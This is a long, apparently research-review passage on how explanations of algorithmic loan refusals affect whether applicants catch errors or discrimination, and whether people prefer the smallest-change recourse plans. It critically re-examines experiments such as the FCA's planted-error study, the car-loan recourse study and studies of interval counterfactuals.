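| | Plain letter: accept | Plain letter: challenge | Detailed letter: accept | Detailed letter: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound refusal (80 people) | 60 | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| Unsound refusal (20 people) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
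| Total | 64 | 36 | 80 | 20 |

The detailed letter raises acceptance from 64 to 80, so a lender that looked only at the average would choose it. But only 4 of the 16 additional people are accepting a sound decision. The other 12 are accepting a decision they should have challenged. The number who respond correctly, by accepting a sound refusal or challenging an unsound one, falls from 76 to 68. With the detailed letter, people accept 80% of both sound and unsound refusals, so their acceptance no longer depends on whether the lender was right.

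The number of correct responses can mislead too. A letter that persuaded everyone to accept the refusal would produce 80 correct responses, more than the plain letter, even though nobody would challenge an error. Researchers therefore need to report results for sound and unsound refusals separately. The two mistakes also differ in seriousness, since a needless challenge may take an afternoon, while someone may lose a house because of an unchallenged error.

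### The FCA's planted errors

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) is the main report on the British regulator's experiment, which measured both kinds of response. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine making five credit card applications. For each one, participants read a profile to treat as true, the result, and a message about how an algorithm had helped the card provider decide. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors. Participants could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and the researchers paid them for each correct answer.

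One of the five decisions was a sound approval and one a sound refusal. The other three were refusals with planted errors:

- **Wrong data input.** The message listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the profile. This was the only error that participants could confirm by comparing the two.
- **Overreliance on one feature.** The algorithm refused an applicant because of one debt collection account and ignored an income of £180,000.
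- **A relevant feature ignored.** The algorithm counted a late payment and heavy use of a small credit limit against an applicant, but took no account of an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of message. The control message listed six pieces of data about the applicant, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show which ones mattered. The second kind listed only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt. The third combined the first two but covered only the features considered. The fourth added the decision rule, for example that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts. The table gives the share of control participants who judged each decision correctly and, for the other groups, the difference from the control in percentage points.

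| Decision | Control | Ranked features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Sound refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Learning how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at catching wrong data but much less likely to challenge faulty logic. They understood the algorithm better in one respect, since the share who could identify its most important feature rose by 16 to 18 points, from 67%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who read about the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic, but not whether the logic made sense.

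Part of the gap may have another explanation. In the £180,000 case, the control message listed the applicant's income beside an average of £43,166, while the ranked-features message contained only the debt collection account. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but the control group may have challenged more often because their message reminded them of the applicant's strengths. The effect of the decision rule is clearer, because the researchers added it to an otherwise identical message. Correct challenges then fell from 71% to 59% in the overreliance case and from 36% to 31% where the algorithm ignored a relevant feature.

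The messages warned applicants that the provider would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason, so it also matters whether challengers identified the error. In the wrong-data case, the FCA's annex reports that 69% of challengers in the control group chose the right reason, compared with 80% of challengers who saw ranked features. Multiplied by the share who challenged, these figures imply that the ranking raised the proportion of all participants who objected for the right reason from about 64% to about three quarters. Where the algorithm had ignored a relevant feature, the same calculation gives a fall from about 31% to 16%. The ranking therefore helped more with data errors than the table suggests, and did more harm when the algorithm had ignored a feature.

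But people's attitudes improved. In the control group, 62% thought they had enough information, and the other messages raised this by 12 to 16 points. Confidence rose by 4 to 6 points from 72%, which Belton and colleagues contrast with the decline in judgment. However, the question measured how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong. Someone can be confident about that and still fail to notice that a decision is wrong.

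The researchers also decided which refusals were unsound, using their own predictions of who would miss a payment. They acknowledge that real lenders set their own criteria. A participant who accepted the refusal of a high earner with a debt in collection may have favoured stricter lending criteria. That objection doesn't apply to the wrong-data case, where over 90% of participants in every group challenged the decision.

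### A refusal decided by gender

John-Mathews studied whether explanations help people denounce discrimination, which the paper calls their "denunciatory power". The 800 participants imagined being a woman whom the model rejected but would have approved if she were a man. The model used gender for half of the participants, but for the other half it did not, and gender was left off the list of inputs. Each half was split into four groups of 100, and each group saw either no explanation, a points system, a feature-importance chart or two counterfactuals.

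| Explanation | Critical comments, gender used | Critical comments, gender not used | Fairness, gender used | Fairness, gender not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported | 3.5 | Not reported |
| Points system | 51% | 35% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Feature importance | 55% | 44% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

People who saw the feature-importance chart rated fairness and trust significantly lower when the model used gender. Those who saw the points system made significantly more critical comments when it did, although John-Mathews credits only the chart with denunciatory power. Those who saw counterfactuals showed no detectable difference on any measure. Whether or not the model used gender, they read the same two counterfactuals, which were to borrow between 3,000 and 4,000 euros instead of 1,500, or to repay within 12 months instead of 26. Neither mentioned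 gender, because an applicant cannot act on it.

John-Mathews worries about companies choosing explanations by testing them on customers. Among participants facing the sexist refusal, counterfactuals cut critical comments to 38%, from 55% with no explanation. No other type of explanation made a significant difference. A company that wanted the fewest complaints would therefore choose the explanation that revealed least about the discrimination, even if nobody there intended to hide it. John-Mathews does not report how many people criticised an unexplained refusal when the model ignored gender, so the counterfactuals may have reduced unwarranted criticism just as much.

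The wish to contest did not differ significantly between any groups. The paper reports it in percentages, such as 66% and 43% for the feature-importance chart, but if these were shares of people, a gap that large would be significant with 100 people per group. The figures are more likely to be average ratings of 0.66 and 0.43 on the scale from −2 to 2, which would mean participants were only mildly inclined to contest.

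A flaw in the points system could have produced some of the extra criticism. In the sexist version, as printed in the paper's appendix, the entries that apply to the woman add up to 243, above the 210 needed for approval, but the letter gives her total as 201. In the version without gender, the entries do add up to 201. Participants who checked the sum in the sexist version had a good reason to object that was unrelated to sexism. They could also see that a man would have scored only two points more.

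When the model used gender, critical comments among people who read the points system or the chart rose from 46% to 62% in the more educated group and from 31% to 40% in the less educated group. Only the first increase was significant, and the study did not test whether the two differed. John-Mathews concludes that relying on explanations to expose discrimination would protect already disadvantaged people least, and proposes either that regulators have experts audit the models or that companies test their explanations of simulated sexist refusals on many kinds of people.

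A lender can also discriminate without using gender directly. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), participants took the operator's role and predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Feature-importance explanations helped them notice bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the borrower's university, which could indicate gender because some borrowers had attended women's colleges. In both cases, the explanations made participants agree more with the biased predictions. Participants recognised the indirect bias more often, and made fairer decisions, after the researchers disclosed both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. An applicant who read that her university had counted against her would probably need similar information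 to recognise the bias.

### Empty and misleading explanations

An empty explanation sounds like a reason but contains no information, as in "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." Researchers call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with them. In one about recommendations, real and empty explanations both made a system seem more trustworthy. In another, empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier.

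The experiment closest to a loan refusal concerned online moderation, where a platform removes something a person has posted. Empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but had no such effect for AI moderators. In another experiment, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. An empty rejection letter might therefore placate a loan applicant more if it came from a loan officer than from an algorithm, though the stakes are much lower for a deleted post than for a mortgage.

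People can be satisfied with an empty explanation and still learn less from it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found users equally satisfied with empty and actionable explanations. But in a chess-puzzle experiment described in *Beyond Satisfaction*, people did better on tests after actionable explanations. Chess is very different from lending, but the puzzles have correct answers, so researchers could measure what people had learned.

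Accurate information can also build unwarranted trust. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, participants judged whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. The fullest explanation gave true information about the model's accuracy, the candidate's scores and similar candidates, but didn't describe how the model made its predictions. People who saw it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. No participant fully worked out the model's rule. A lender could write a similar letter about its data and accuracy, but a rejected applicant may resent the decision, while these participants were judging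 strangers.

Explanations that omit the objectionable part of a model can mislead people further. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed 41 law students either a biased model for bail decisions or one of three explanations of it, and asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw the two explanations that omitted race and gender, even though both explanations matched the model's predictions in more than 97% of cases. The groups had only about ten people each, so 9.1% is probably one student, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The students were judging a tool for courts, so they were more like a lender's compliance staff than its applicants. Another six students could explore several explanations of the model, and only one of the six trusted the model.

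Other studies of AI users give mixed evidence on how general the problem is. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), confidence in incorrect predictions tended to rise as the model's explanations became fuller. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were worst at spotting a language model's wrong answers when given the explanations rated most helpful. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised self-reported trust, and people distrusted a very bad classifier whatever explanation they saw.

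Researchers can also design explanations to expose a model's faults. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with AI help. Visual explanations of the AI's bias led to significantly fairer decisions than AI help without explanations or no AI at all, but they made the platform harder to use. A designer who relied on users' ratings of the platform might have removed the explanations.

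### When the refusal is sound

Defenders of acceptance can reply that feeling fairly treated has value whether or not the outcome was justified. An applicant who cannot afford a loan still benefits from a considerate letter that she understands, which may spare her weeks of resentment or a hopeless appeal without hiding anything from her.

This reply is stronger if most refusals are sound, which depends on what "sound" means. If a lender turns down applicants who each have a 30% risk of default, about seven in ten of them would have repaid. Most of these refusals are mistakes if a sound refusal is one where the applicant would have defaulted, but no explanation could show which ones. If unsound refusals are only those based on wrong data, faulty logic or discrimination, they may be a small share of the total, though none of these experiments measured it.

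The FCA results allow a rough estimate of the gains and losses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are unsound, divided equally among the three planted errors. About 37 of those 50 people would challenge the decision after the control message, compared with about 30 after the combined message with the decision rule. The combined message would also lead about 150 more of the 950 people with sound refusals to feel that they had enough information. A defender of acceptance could reasonably value that gain. But six or seven people would lose credit they should have had, and a right to appeal would not help them if they saw no reason to use it.

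The fuller messages also did not increase warranted acceptance, since more than 90% of people in every group accepted the sound decisions. This result may not hold for real refusals. Participants were paid for accurate answers and had not lost anything, whereas a disappointed applicant may be much less willing to accept a sound decision and may benefit more from a good explanation.

Lenders can avoid part of this conflict by not relying on applicants to find every kind of error. Schoeffer and Kuehl write that the people affected by these systems should not be mainly responsible for checking them, although they may benefit from being able to when auditors fail. A woman who reads one letter cannot see whether the lender approved a man with the same finances, but an auditor with access to all the lender's decisions can. The auditor may have no way of knowing that the lender's data still lists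 a debt she paid off last year. She can spot that mistake if the letter shows her the data.

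## Do people prefer the plan with the smallest change?

Most recourse algorithms recommend the smallest change to an applicant's profile that would get her approved. Their designers expect applicants to find one shortcoming a more sensible reason for a refusal than ten, because people tend to prefer explanations that cite fewer causes. They also expect applicants to be more willing to attempt a smaller change, because it should take less effort. Few researchers had tested either prediction on people. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review which found that only 21% of studies had tested a specific counterfactual method on users.

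### The car-loan experiment

The most direct test is the 2024 car-loan experiment by Tominaga and colleagues. The 362 Japanese participants had no existing loans and earned less than 10 million yen a year. They imagined applying for a two-year loan equal to a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, job title, working hours and use of LinkedIn. Two weeks later they received a refusal and five plans.

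The researchers built these plans from the profiles of 3,683 Japanese workers who had disclosed their income in the team's earlier survey. For each participant, they looked for workers who earned at least about a third more and whose profiles the participant could in principle reach. A plan consisted of every change needed to match one of these workers' profiles. It could include gaining a degree or a promotion, for example, but not losing one. Each participant received one of the plans with the fewest changes, one of those with the smallest total change, and three picked at random.

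This produced 1,810 evaluations. The researchers dropped 72 because the participant had marked at least one change as impossible, leaving 1,738. That is surprisingly few to drop, given that some plans required an ordinary employee to become company president. Some participants may have misread the form, which asked whether each change was impossible, so "no" meant that they could make it. The analysis therefore probably includes plans that participants could not have carried out.

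Tominaga and colleagues measured the size of each plan in two ways. Sparsity is the number of features that change. Proximity is the summed size of the changes, with each one divided by the range of that feature:

proximity = sum of |new level − old level| / range

A change of category, such as from renting a home to owning one, counts as 1. On both measures, a lower value means a smaller change.

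One participant was an ordinary employee who worked 10 to 12 hours a day. The plan was to become a section chief and work 8 to 10 hours. Job titles have ten levels, and section chief is three levels above employee, so that change counts as 3/9, or 0.33. Working hours have seven levels, so moving down one level counts as 1/6, or 0.17. The plan makes two changes, which gives it a sparsity of 2, and their sizes add up to a proximity of 0.50.

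The same arithmetic gives some odd results. A person either uses LinkedIn or doesn't, so starting to use it counts as 1. Rising from employee to president also counts as 1, because it covers all nine steps. Starting to use LinkedIn therefore counts as twice as large a change as becoming a section chief with shorter hours. The paper also lists a few distances that don't match its formula. For instance, it gives 0.40 for going from junior college to university, which is one step out of four and should count as 0.25.

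### Fitting a curve to the ratings

Participants rated each plan for perceived reasonableness and willingness to act. Tominaga and colleagues analysed both ratings with a generalised additive mixed model, which works roughly like this:

rating = the person's baseline + a curve that depends on distance, adjusted for the person + noise

The baseline accounts for people who rate everything low. The data determine the shape of the curve, because a straight line would imply that going from one change to two puts people off exactly as much as going from nine to ten. Tominaga and colleagues report the averages in their supplement, on a scale where 4 is neutral.

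| Rating | Average (1–7) | As sparsity increases | As proximity increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reasonableness | 3.3 | No detectable change (p = 1.00) | No detectable change (p = 0.35) |
| Willingness to act | 2.6 | Falls, then levels off (p < 0.001) | Falls, then levels off (p < 0.001) |

The prediction about effort was partly right. Participants were less willing to carry out larger plans, but beyond a certain size, further increases made no difference. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which repeats the test with language models instead of people, also finds lower willingness for larger plans. The prediction about simplicity was wrong, since participants found small plans no more reasonable than large ones.

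The levelling off may partly reflect the rating scale. A participant who answers "Strongly no" to a plan with six changes cannot give a lower answer to one with ten, even if she likes it less. Tominaga and colleagues suggest that algorithms should set a firm upper limit on distance. This would remove plans that hardly anyone wants to attempt, but some applicants might receive no plan. The experiment gives little reason to think that an applicant whose options all lie beyond the limit would prefer the nearest one.

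On average, distance had no clear effect on how reasonable people found a plan, but the effect varied significantly between participants. Some probably found plans with smaller changes more reasonable, while others favoured larger changes on this measure. An algorithm that minimises distance would therefore suit only some people.

### "That's it?"

Participants' comments suggest why the two ratings differed. A junior college graduate who learned that a university degree would have secured the loan wrote "That's it?" and gave the plan 2 out of 7 for reasonableness. A degree takes years, so the participant probably meant that the difference between the two profiles was too slight to justify a refusal, not that a degree would be easy to get. Another participant, whose plan was to telework for 2 to 4 hours a day instead of less than 2, wrote "Almost same" and gave it 1.

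A plan with large changes could make the refusal easier to understand. One plan contained ten changes, including owning a home and having at least 20 years' service instead of three to five. The participant gave it 6 for reasonableness and wrote, "I think it's a solid reason, so I don't blame it". Another participant, whose plan also had ten changes, gave it 5 and explained, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". The plan seems to have made the refusal convincing to this participant by making them feel inadequate, which few lenders would consider a success.

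When participants considered whether to act, they thought about time, money and how much they wanted the car. One participant, who only needed to stay in the same job a little longer, rated the plan 6 and wrote, "All I have to do is wait a little". Another, whose plan required 11 changes including a doctorate, rated it 1 and wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan".

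Any cut-off produces near misses. The invented lender described earlier rejects an applicant who scores 5.9 and approves one who scores 6. A plan for closing that gap will involve a small, easy change, which is hard to accept as the reason for a rejection. The lender could explain that it has to draw the line somewhere and that the applicant fell just below it. No participants read an explanation like this, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

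These comments illustrate the split but don't show how common each reaction was, because Tominaga and colleagues looked specifically for people who had found small plans unreasonable and large plans reasonable. Average reasonableness did not rise with distance, so others must have felt the opposite.

### The reason that no plan mentioned

The imaginary lender rejected every loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income. The participants had all asked for a third of their income, so they were all refused. Someone who earned 3 million yen and asked for 1 million could have borrowed only 750,000, and would have needed an income of 4 million to get the full amount. But the plans did not mention income or the size of the loan, and the researchers never told participants about the rule.

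They left income out on purpose, because otherwise every plan would have included a raise and participants might have reacted mainly to that. Leaving it out let the researchers create one-change plans involving many different features. But the plans lacked recourse validity, meaning that no change to the facts they cited could reverse the decision. A promotion might have helped by bringing higher pay, but teleworking for another hour or two would not. The participant who thought telework was a poor reason for the refusal was right, because the refusal wasn't based on telework.

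This could have hidden a preference for simple explanations. A plan with one change might cite only telework, while a plan with ten is likely to include a job title or years of service, which people associate with higher pay. If participants looked for at least one credible reason in each plan, longer plans were more likely to contain one. The simplicity of small plans could then have offset their implausibility, leaving no difference on average. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because the researchers did not vary the size of a plan independently of its content.

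The ratings of willingness to act are less vulnerable to this problem. Participants read on the form that the ideal profile would have got them approved, so they could judge the effort even if the reason seemed silly, though some may still have doubted that the plan would work. The form also described every plan as having "minimal change costs", even those picked at random. A participant who read this above a list of 11 changes had good reason to distrust the system, which may have lowered both ratings.

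*Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) proposed a distance measure that keeps irrelevant features unchanged. The researchers identified these features by their weak correlation with the decision, by their small contribution to predicting it, or by asking users which features they considered irrelevant. In data from a loan study, minimising the new measure made plans more acceptable, and asking users was a particularly good way to identify which features to leave out. This fits the idea that implausible reasons had lowered the ratings of plans with small changes.

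However, relying on users' opinions can hide what affects the decision. A postcode may matter even if applicants consider it irrelevant, and they will not learn this from a plan that leaves it unchanged.

### Giving each person her own weights

Measuring the size of a change in the same way for everyone ignores differences in what people can do. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure how hard each applicant finds each change. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, people standing in for applicants preferred the new algorithm's plans in 57% of cases and the strongest existing method's plans in 25%, with no overall preference in the remaining 18%. But they judged the plans by preferences the researchers had assigned to the applicants, not by their own.

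Asking people to put a number on the difficulty of a change is awkward, and it is easier for them to say which of two changes they would rather make. Rawal and Lakkaraju's *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) turns such choices into costs using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each feature f has a strength β, which is higher for features that are easier to change. The probability that a person finds f easier to change than g is

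e^β(f) / (e^β(f) + e^β(g))

If debt has a strength of 1 and income a strength of 0, the model predicts that she will call debt easier to change than income 73% of the time. The cost of changing a feature is the negative of its strength.

When an algorithm uses these costs as weights, people's answers alone do not determine which plan has the lower total cost. The probabilities depend only on the gap between strengths, so the costs fit the comparisons equally well if they all rise by the same amount. Suppose one plan changes debt by half its range and another changes income by a fifth of its range. If debt costs 0.5 and income 1.5, the totals are 0.25 for the debt plan and 0.30 for the income plan, so the debt plan has the lower cost. If debt costs 2 and income 3, the gap is the same, but the totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so the income plan has the lower cost. The result therefore also depends on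 the researcher's assumptions about the overall level of costs.

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the approach in simulations. Choudhury and colleagues tested it with people, beginning with a pilot in which 20 crowdworkers each considered 20 imaginary loan refusals. For each refusal, participants chose between a plan with a smaller plain distance and one with a smaller weighted distance. The researchers had set the weights using their own judgment of how hard each change would be. Participants chose the plan with the smaller plain distance 64% of the time and the plan with fewer changes about 70% of the time.

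Choudhury and colleagues interpret these figures as a failure of the standard measures, but the smaller change did better than the 50% expected from random choice. Size of change was also clearly better than the researchers' guesses about what people would find hard at predicting participants' choices. The pilot included only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so the figures do not show how often people would prefer the nearest plan among all the plans an applicant might receive. The comments revealed large differences between people. For example, two participants who ranked the five features put the loan amount at opposite ends of their rankings.

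In the main study, 41 people in the United States each had two interviews of about an hour. In the first, each person made 25 choices between plans, which the researchers used to calculate that person's weights. In the second, they considered new refusals in which one plan had the lower plain distance and the other had the lower distance under their own weights. On average, they chose the plan with the lower weighted distance 80.2% of the time. Thirty-one people did so in at least 70% of cases, and only two chose the other plan more than half the time.

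This is the best evidence so far that personal weights predict choices better than plain distance does, because the researchers calculated the weights before participants saw the new refusals. However, the researchers recruited many participants through student mailing lists and personal contacts, and all participants were imagining somebody else's finances. The study also did not test whether the 25 comparisons work better than a single question, such as asking people to rank the five features from easiest to hardest.

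### Changes that are too big and changes that are welcome

Choudhury and colleagues also suspected that people refuse some changes however good the rest of the plan is. An interviewer looked for such limits by gradually making a participant's chosen plan harder. Someone who preferred a raise from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less might next consider a raise to $6,000, then $6,500, until they switched plans or rejected both. One participant would not pick any plan that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

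A person who rejects both plans has clearly reached a limit, but one who switches may only have decided that borrowing less is now easier, which the weights alone could explain. The interviewers asked for reasons to check this. Still, almost anyone will stop accepting a plan at some point if an interviewer keeps raising the requirement, so the procedure was bound to find some limits.

The researchers used these findings to build a two-stage model, in which an applicant first discards any plan that exceeds one of her limits, then chooses the remaining plan with the lowest weighted distance. Choudhury and colleagues report that the model predicts choices with 84.37% accuracy, or 27 correct predictions out of 32. This figure covers only the scenarios in which participants found both plans acceptable, out of 369 in total. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about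 68% to 93%, a range that includes the 80.2% achieved with the weights alone.

The test also covers only the second stage, because it leaves out the scenarios in which the limits would have ruled out a plan. The researchers tested the model on the same data they used to develop it, which they acknowledge may have inflated the result.

Another part of the study suggests that people don't always want the smallest change. The researchers offered participants a choice between an exact target, such as an income of $5,257.29, and a rounder but higher one, such as $5,500. For someone earning $5,000, the higher target requires a raise almost twice as large. Participants chose the exact target only about half the time, even though it required the smaller change. They said they cared about how achievable the change was and about its long-term benefits, such as those of a higher credit score. Measuring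 plans by distance treats every change as a burden, but many people also want a higher income or credit score.

Personal limits may also leave some people with no plan. With the invented lender, someone who earns 25,000 and cannot earn more scores at most 5, even with no debt, so they can never reach 6. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated applicants and no user ratings. When they barred algorithms from changing features that an applicant could not change, the plans became less realistic and less likely to secure approval. Letting applicants rank or score the difficulty of each change harmed the plans less, but the algorithms still sometimes recommended the changes that applicants liked least.

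Budde and colleagues also found that accounting for individual limits can reveal gaps between social groups in how much effort their plans take and how realistic they are. A lender that looks only at the size of the change could miss these gaps. For example, two applicants may both be one promotion away from approval, but one may work part-time for an employer that never promotes part-time staff.

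### Other measures of a good explanation

Sparsity and proximity are only two of the measures that computer scientists use to evaluate counterfactuals. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these measures with ratings from 167 people. The explanations concerned predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was and whether a patient had heart disease. Each of the 85 explanations received about 24 sets of ratings for qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction.

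Across all the explanations, six of the seven measures, including sparsity and proximity, had almost no correlation with overall ratings (less than 0.1 in either direction). The seventh, a "trust score", had a correlation of 0.31. It compares how close the altered profile is to real cases with the desired outcome and to cases with other outcomes. Even the best-performing type of statistical model that combined measures predicted ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating every time.

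The results also differed by subject. For mushrooms, sparsity and proximity had moderate to strong negative correlations with satisfaction, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely yes") to 4 ("Definitely no"), so this interpretation is correct only if the researchers reversed the scores before calculating the correlations. Otherwise, participants preferred more and larger changes. For obesity, different measures correlated with the ratings, and for heart disease none did.

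With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also made 126 comparisons within subjects, about six of which would look significant by chance. The subjects had not been refused anything and did not have to decide whether to follow a plan, so the study tests whether people find small changes good explanations, not whether they would make those changes. Its results on explanations are consistent with the car-loan experiment's finding that distance poorly predicts people's judgments.

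In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) compared the formulas that algorithms use to measure effort. They proposed four tests of whether a formula meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley-Terry model did best, but only when a language model supplied many additional comparisons. Using a language model in this way makes a general cost formula easier to build. However, a language model with no information about an applicant cannot account for circumstances such as a recent loss of childcare, so its comparisons are no substitute for the personal weights that Choudhury and colleagues collected.

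### What would settle the question

Researchers could first repeat the car-loan experiment with true reasons for refusal, drawn from a simple lending rule based on income, debt and length of employment. They could then vary the size of the change to a single feature, such as a raise of 5%, 10% or 20%, and separately vary the number of features to change. Giving each participant only one plan would keep them from comparing it with the other four. If participants still found small plans no more reasonable than large ones, false reasons could no longer explain the result.

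Researchers could ask the same participants beforehand how hard they would find each change, then compare how well plain distance, Bradley-Terry weights and these answers predict which plans people are willing to attempt. They would need to fix the formulas in advance and test them on new people. The two-stage model has not yet been tested this way.

Only a lender could find out which plans people carry out. It could take refused applicants who have at least two valid routes to approval, randomly recommend either the plan with the smallest change or the one their own answers suggest is easiest, and promise to honour both. A year later, it could count how many people in each group had completed their plan, reapplied and got the loan. If 15% of one group and 20% of the other succeeded, the lender would need about 900 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

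Success rates would matter more than ratings here, because people do not always prefer the explanation that serves them best. In experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, participants planned new applications on behalf of rejected internship candidates. They liked a short list of reasons least, even though it led to as many acceptances as a single counterfactual did. The lender should also report how many applicants had no plan within their limits. Otherwise, an algorithm could achieve a high completion rate by recommending nothing to the people who face the hardest changes.

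## Do ratings predict understanding and behaviour?

A lender that chooses a rejection notice by its ratings assumes that people understand the notices they like and will do what they say they would. Ratings could help the lender identify which applicants are likely to act or decide which notice to send, but they can be useful for one of these purposes and not the other.

A lender that picks the letter more applicants say they would follow may pick the one fewer applicants actually follow, even if those who say yes are more likely to act than those who say no. Suppose it sends letter A to 100 refused applicants and letter B to another 100. After letter A, 60 people say they would follow the advice, and 12 of them do, along with 2 of the other 40. After letter B, 40 people say they would follow it, and 16 of them do, along with 6 of the other 60. With both letters, people who say yes are four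 times as likely to act as people who say no, but 14 people in total follow the advice in letter A and 22 follow the advice in letter B.

### Testing what people have understood

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether people understand a counterfactual better when it gives a range of values instead of a single point. The invented lender's applicant earns 30,000 and owes 2,000. From a single point, she would learn that she could get the loan with an income of 40,000 and the same debt. From a range, she would learn that any income from 40,000 to 50,000 is enough, provided her debt is no more than 2,000. If she reapplied with an income of 41,000 and a debt of 2,500, she would be close to the point, but she would score only 5.7, below the 6 she needs, and the lender would refuse her again. With the range, she would have known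 that a debt above 2,000 might be a problem. The range doesn't cover every route to approval, since an income of 45,000 with a debt of 3,000 also scores 6.

The 252 participants, all in the United States, read mock loan refusals. Each participant saw either points or ranges, shown as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions and could earn a bonus of up to $2 for correct answers. In four questions, they chose which of two changes, if either, was more likely to get an application approved. In another four, they predicted the decision on a new application. In the last four, they saw an approved application and chose the detail most likely to lead to a refusal if it changed slightly.

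People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.33 out of 25, compared with 13.49) and were more satisfied with the explanations. The ratings alone would therefore have identified the notice that people did better with.

The ratings were a less reliable measure of how much people understood. People who saw points got only slightly more answers right than the 4.3 or so expected from guessing, yet they rated their understanding just above the middle of the scale.

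Part of the advantage of ranges comes from the test itself, because a reader can hardly tell which detail is close to its limit if the notice doesn't give the limits. The scores therefore show that ranges contain more of what an applicant needs to know, which is a good reason to use them, but they don't show that people find ranges easier to read. The experiment also had no group without an explanation.

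VanNostrand and colleagues also examined whether people could judge their own understanding. Self-rated understanding and confidence (how often people answered "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely") together explained 24% of the variation in test scores. But this analysis pooled people who had seen points with people who had seen ranges, and ranges raised both the ratings and the scores. Judging by the reported effect sizes, the difference between the two groups could account for roughly half of the 24%. The link between ratings and scores is therefore probably weaker among people who read the same notice.

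Tables, sentences and number lines led to similar levels of understanding, but people who read sentences took about 8.2 minutes to answer the questions, compared with 6.0 minutes for people who saw number lines. An applicant with no bonus to earn might not spend the extra time.

Participants' comments help explain the scores. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 assumed that an application close to the point would probably succeed. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether each value fell inside its range. But 69 participants across both groups could not see why the lender wanted those values, especially when an explanation recommended a lower income or a larger loan. One found the explanation clear but said that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Like some participants in the car-loan experiment, this person understood what the lender wanted but did not accept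 it as a reason.

### Points and intervals in another task

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, included a group without explanations, but their 236 participants were estimating Dutch house prices with an AI's help and had no refusal to deal with. Each participant saw no explanation, feature-importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. The experiment had three stages:

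- For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation, then gave their own estimate of the price.
- For another 20, they saw only the details of the house and estimated both its price and what the AI would predict.
- For the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the AI's estimate or their own. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

Only intervals produced significantly better results than no explanation. People who saw them made smaller errors in the first stage. They also chose the AI more often in the last stage when they could see all ten features of a house, but not when the researchers hid three.

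Röber and colleagues treat accuracy in the first stage as a sign that people understood the model, but a participant could also be accurate by copying the AI's estimate without understanding the model. Predicting the AI's estimate in the second stage is a more direct test, and no explanation significantly improved or worsened those predictions. The study also doesn't show that intervals are better than points. In the first stage, intervals reduced errors by 0.16 on a standardised scale and points by 0.12, and no type of explanation differed significantly from another. The case for using ranges in loan notices therefore rests mainly on the loan experiment.

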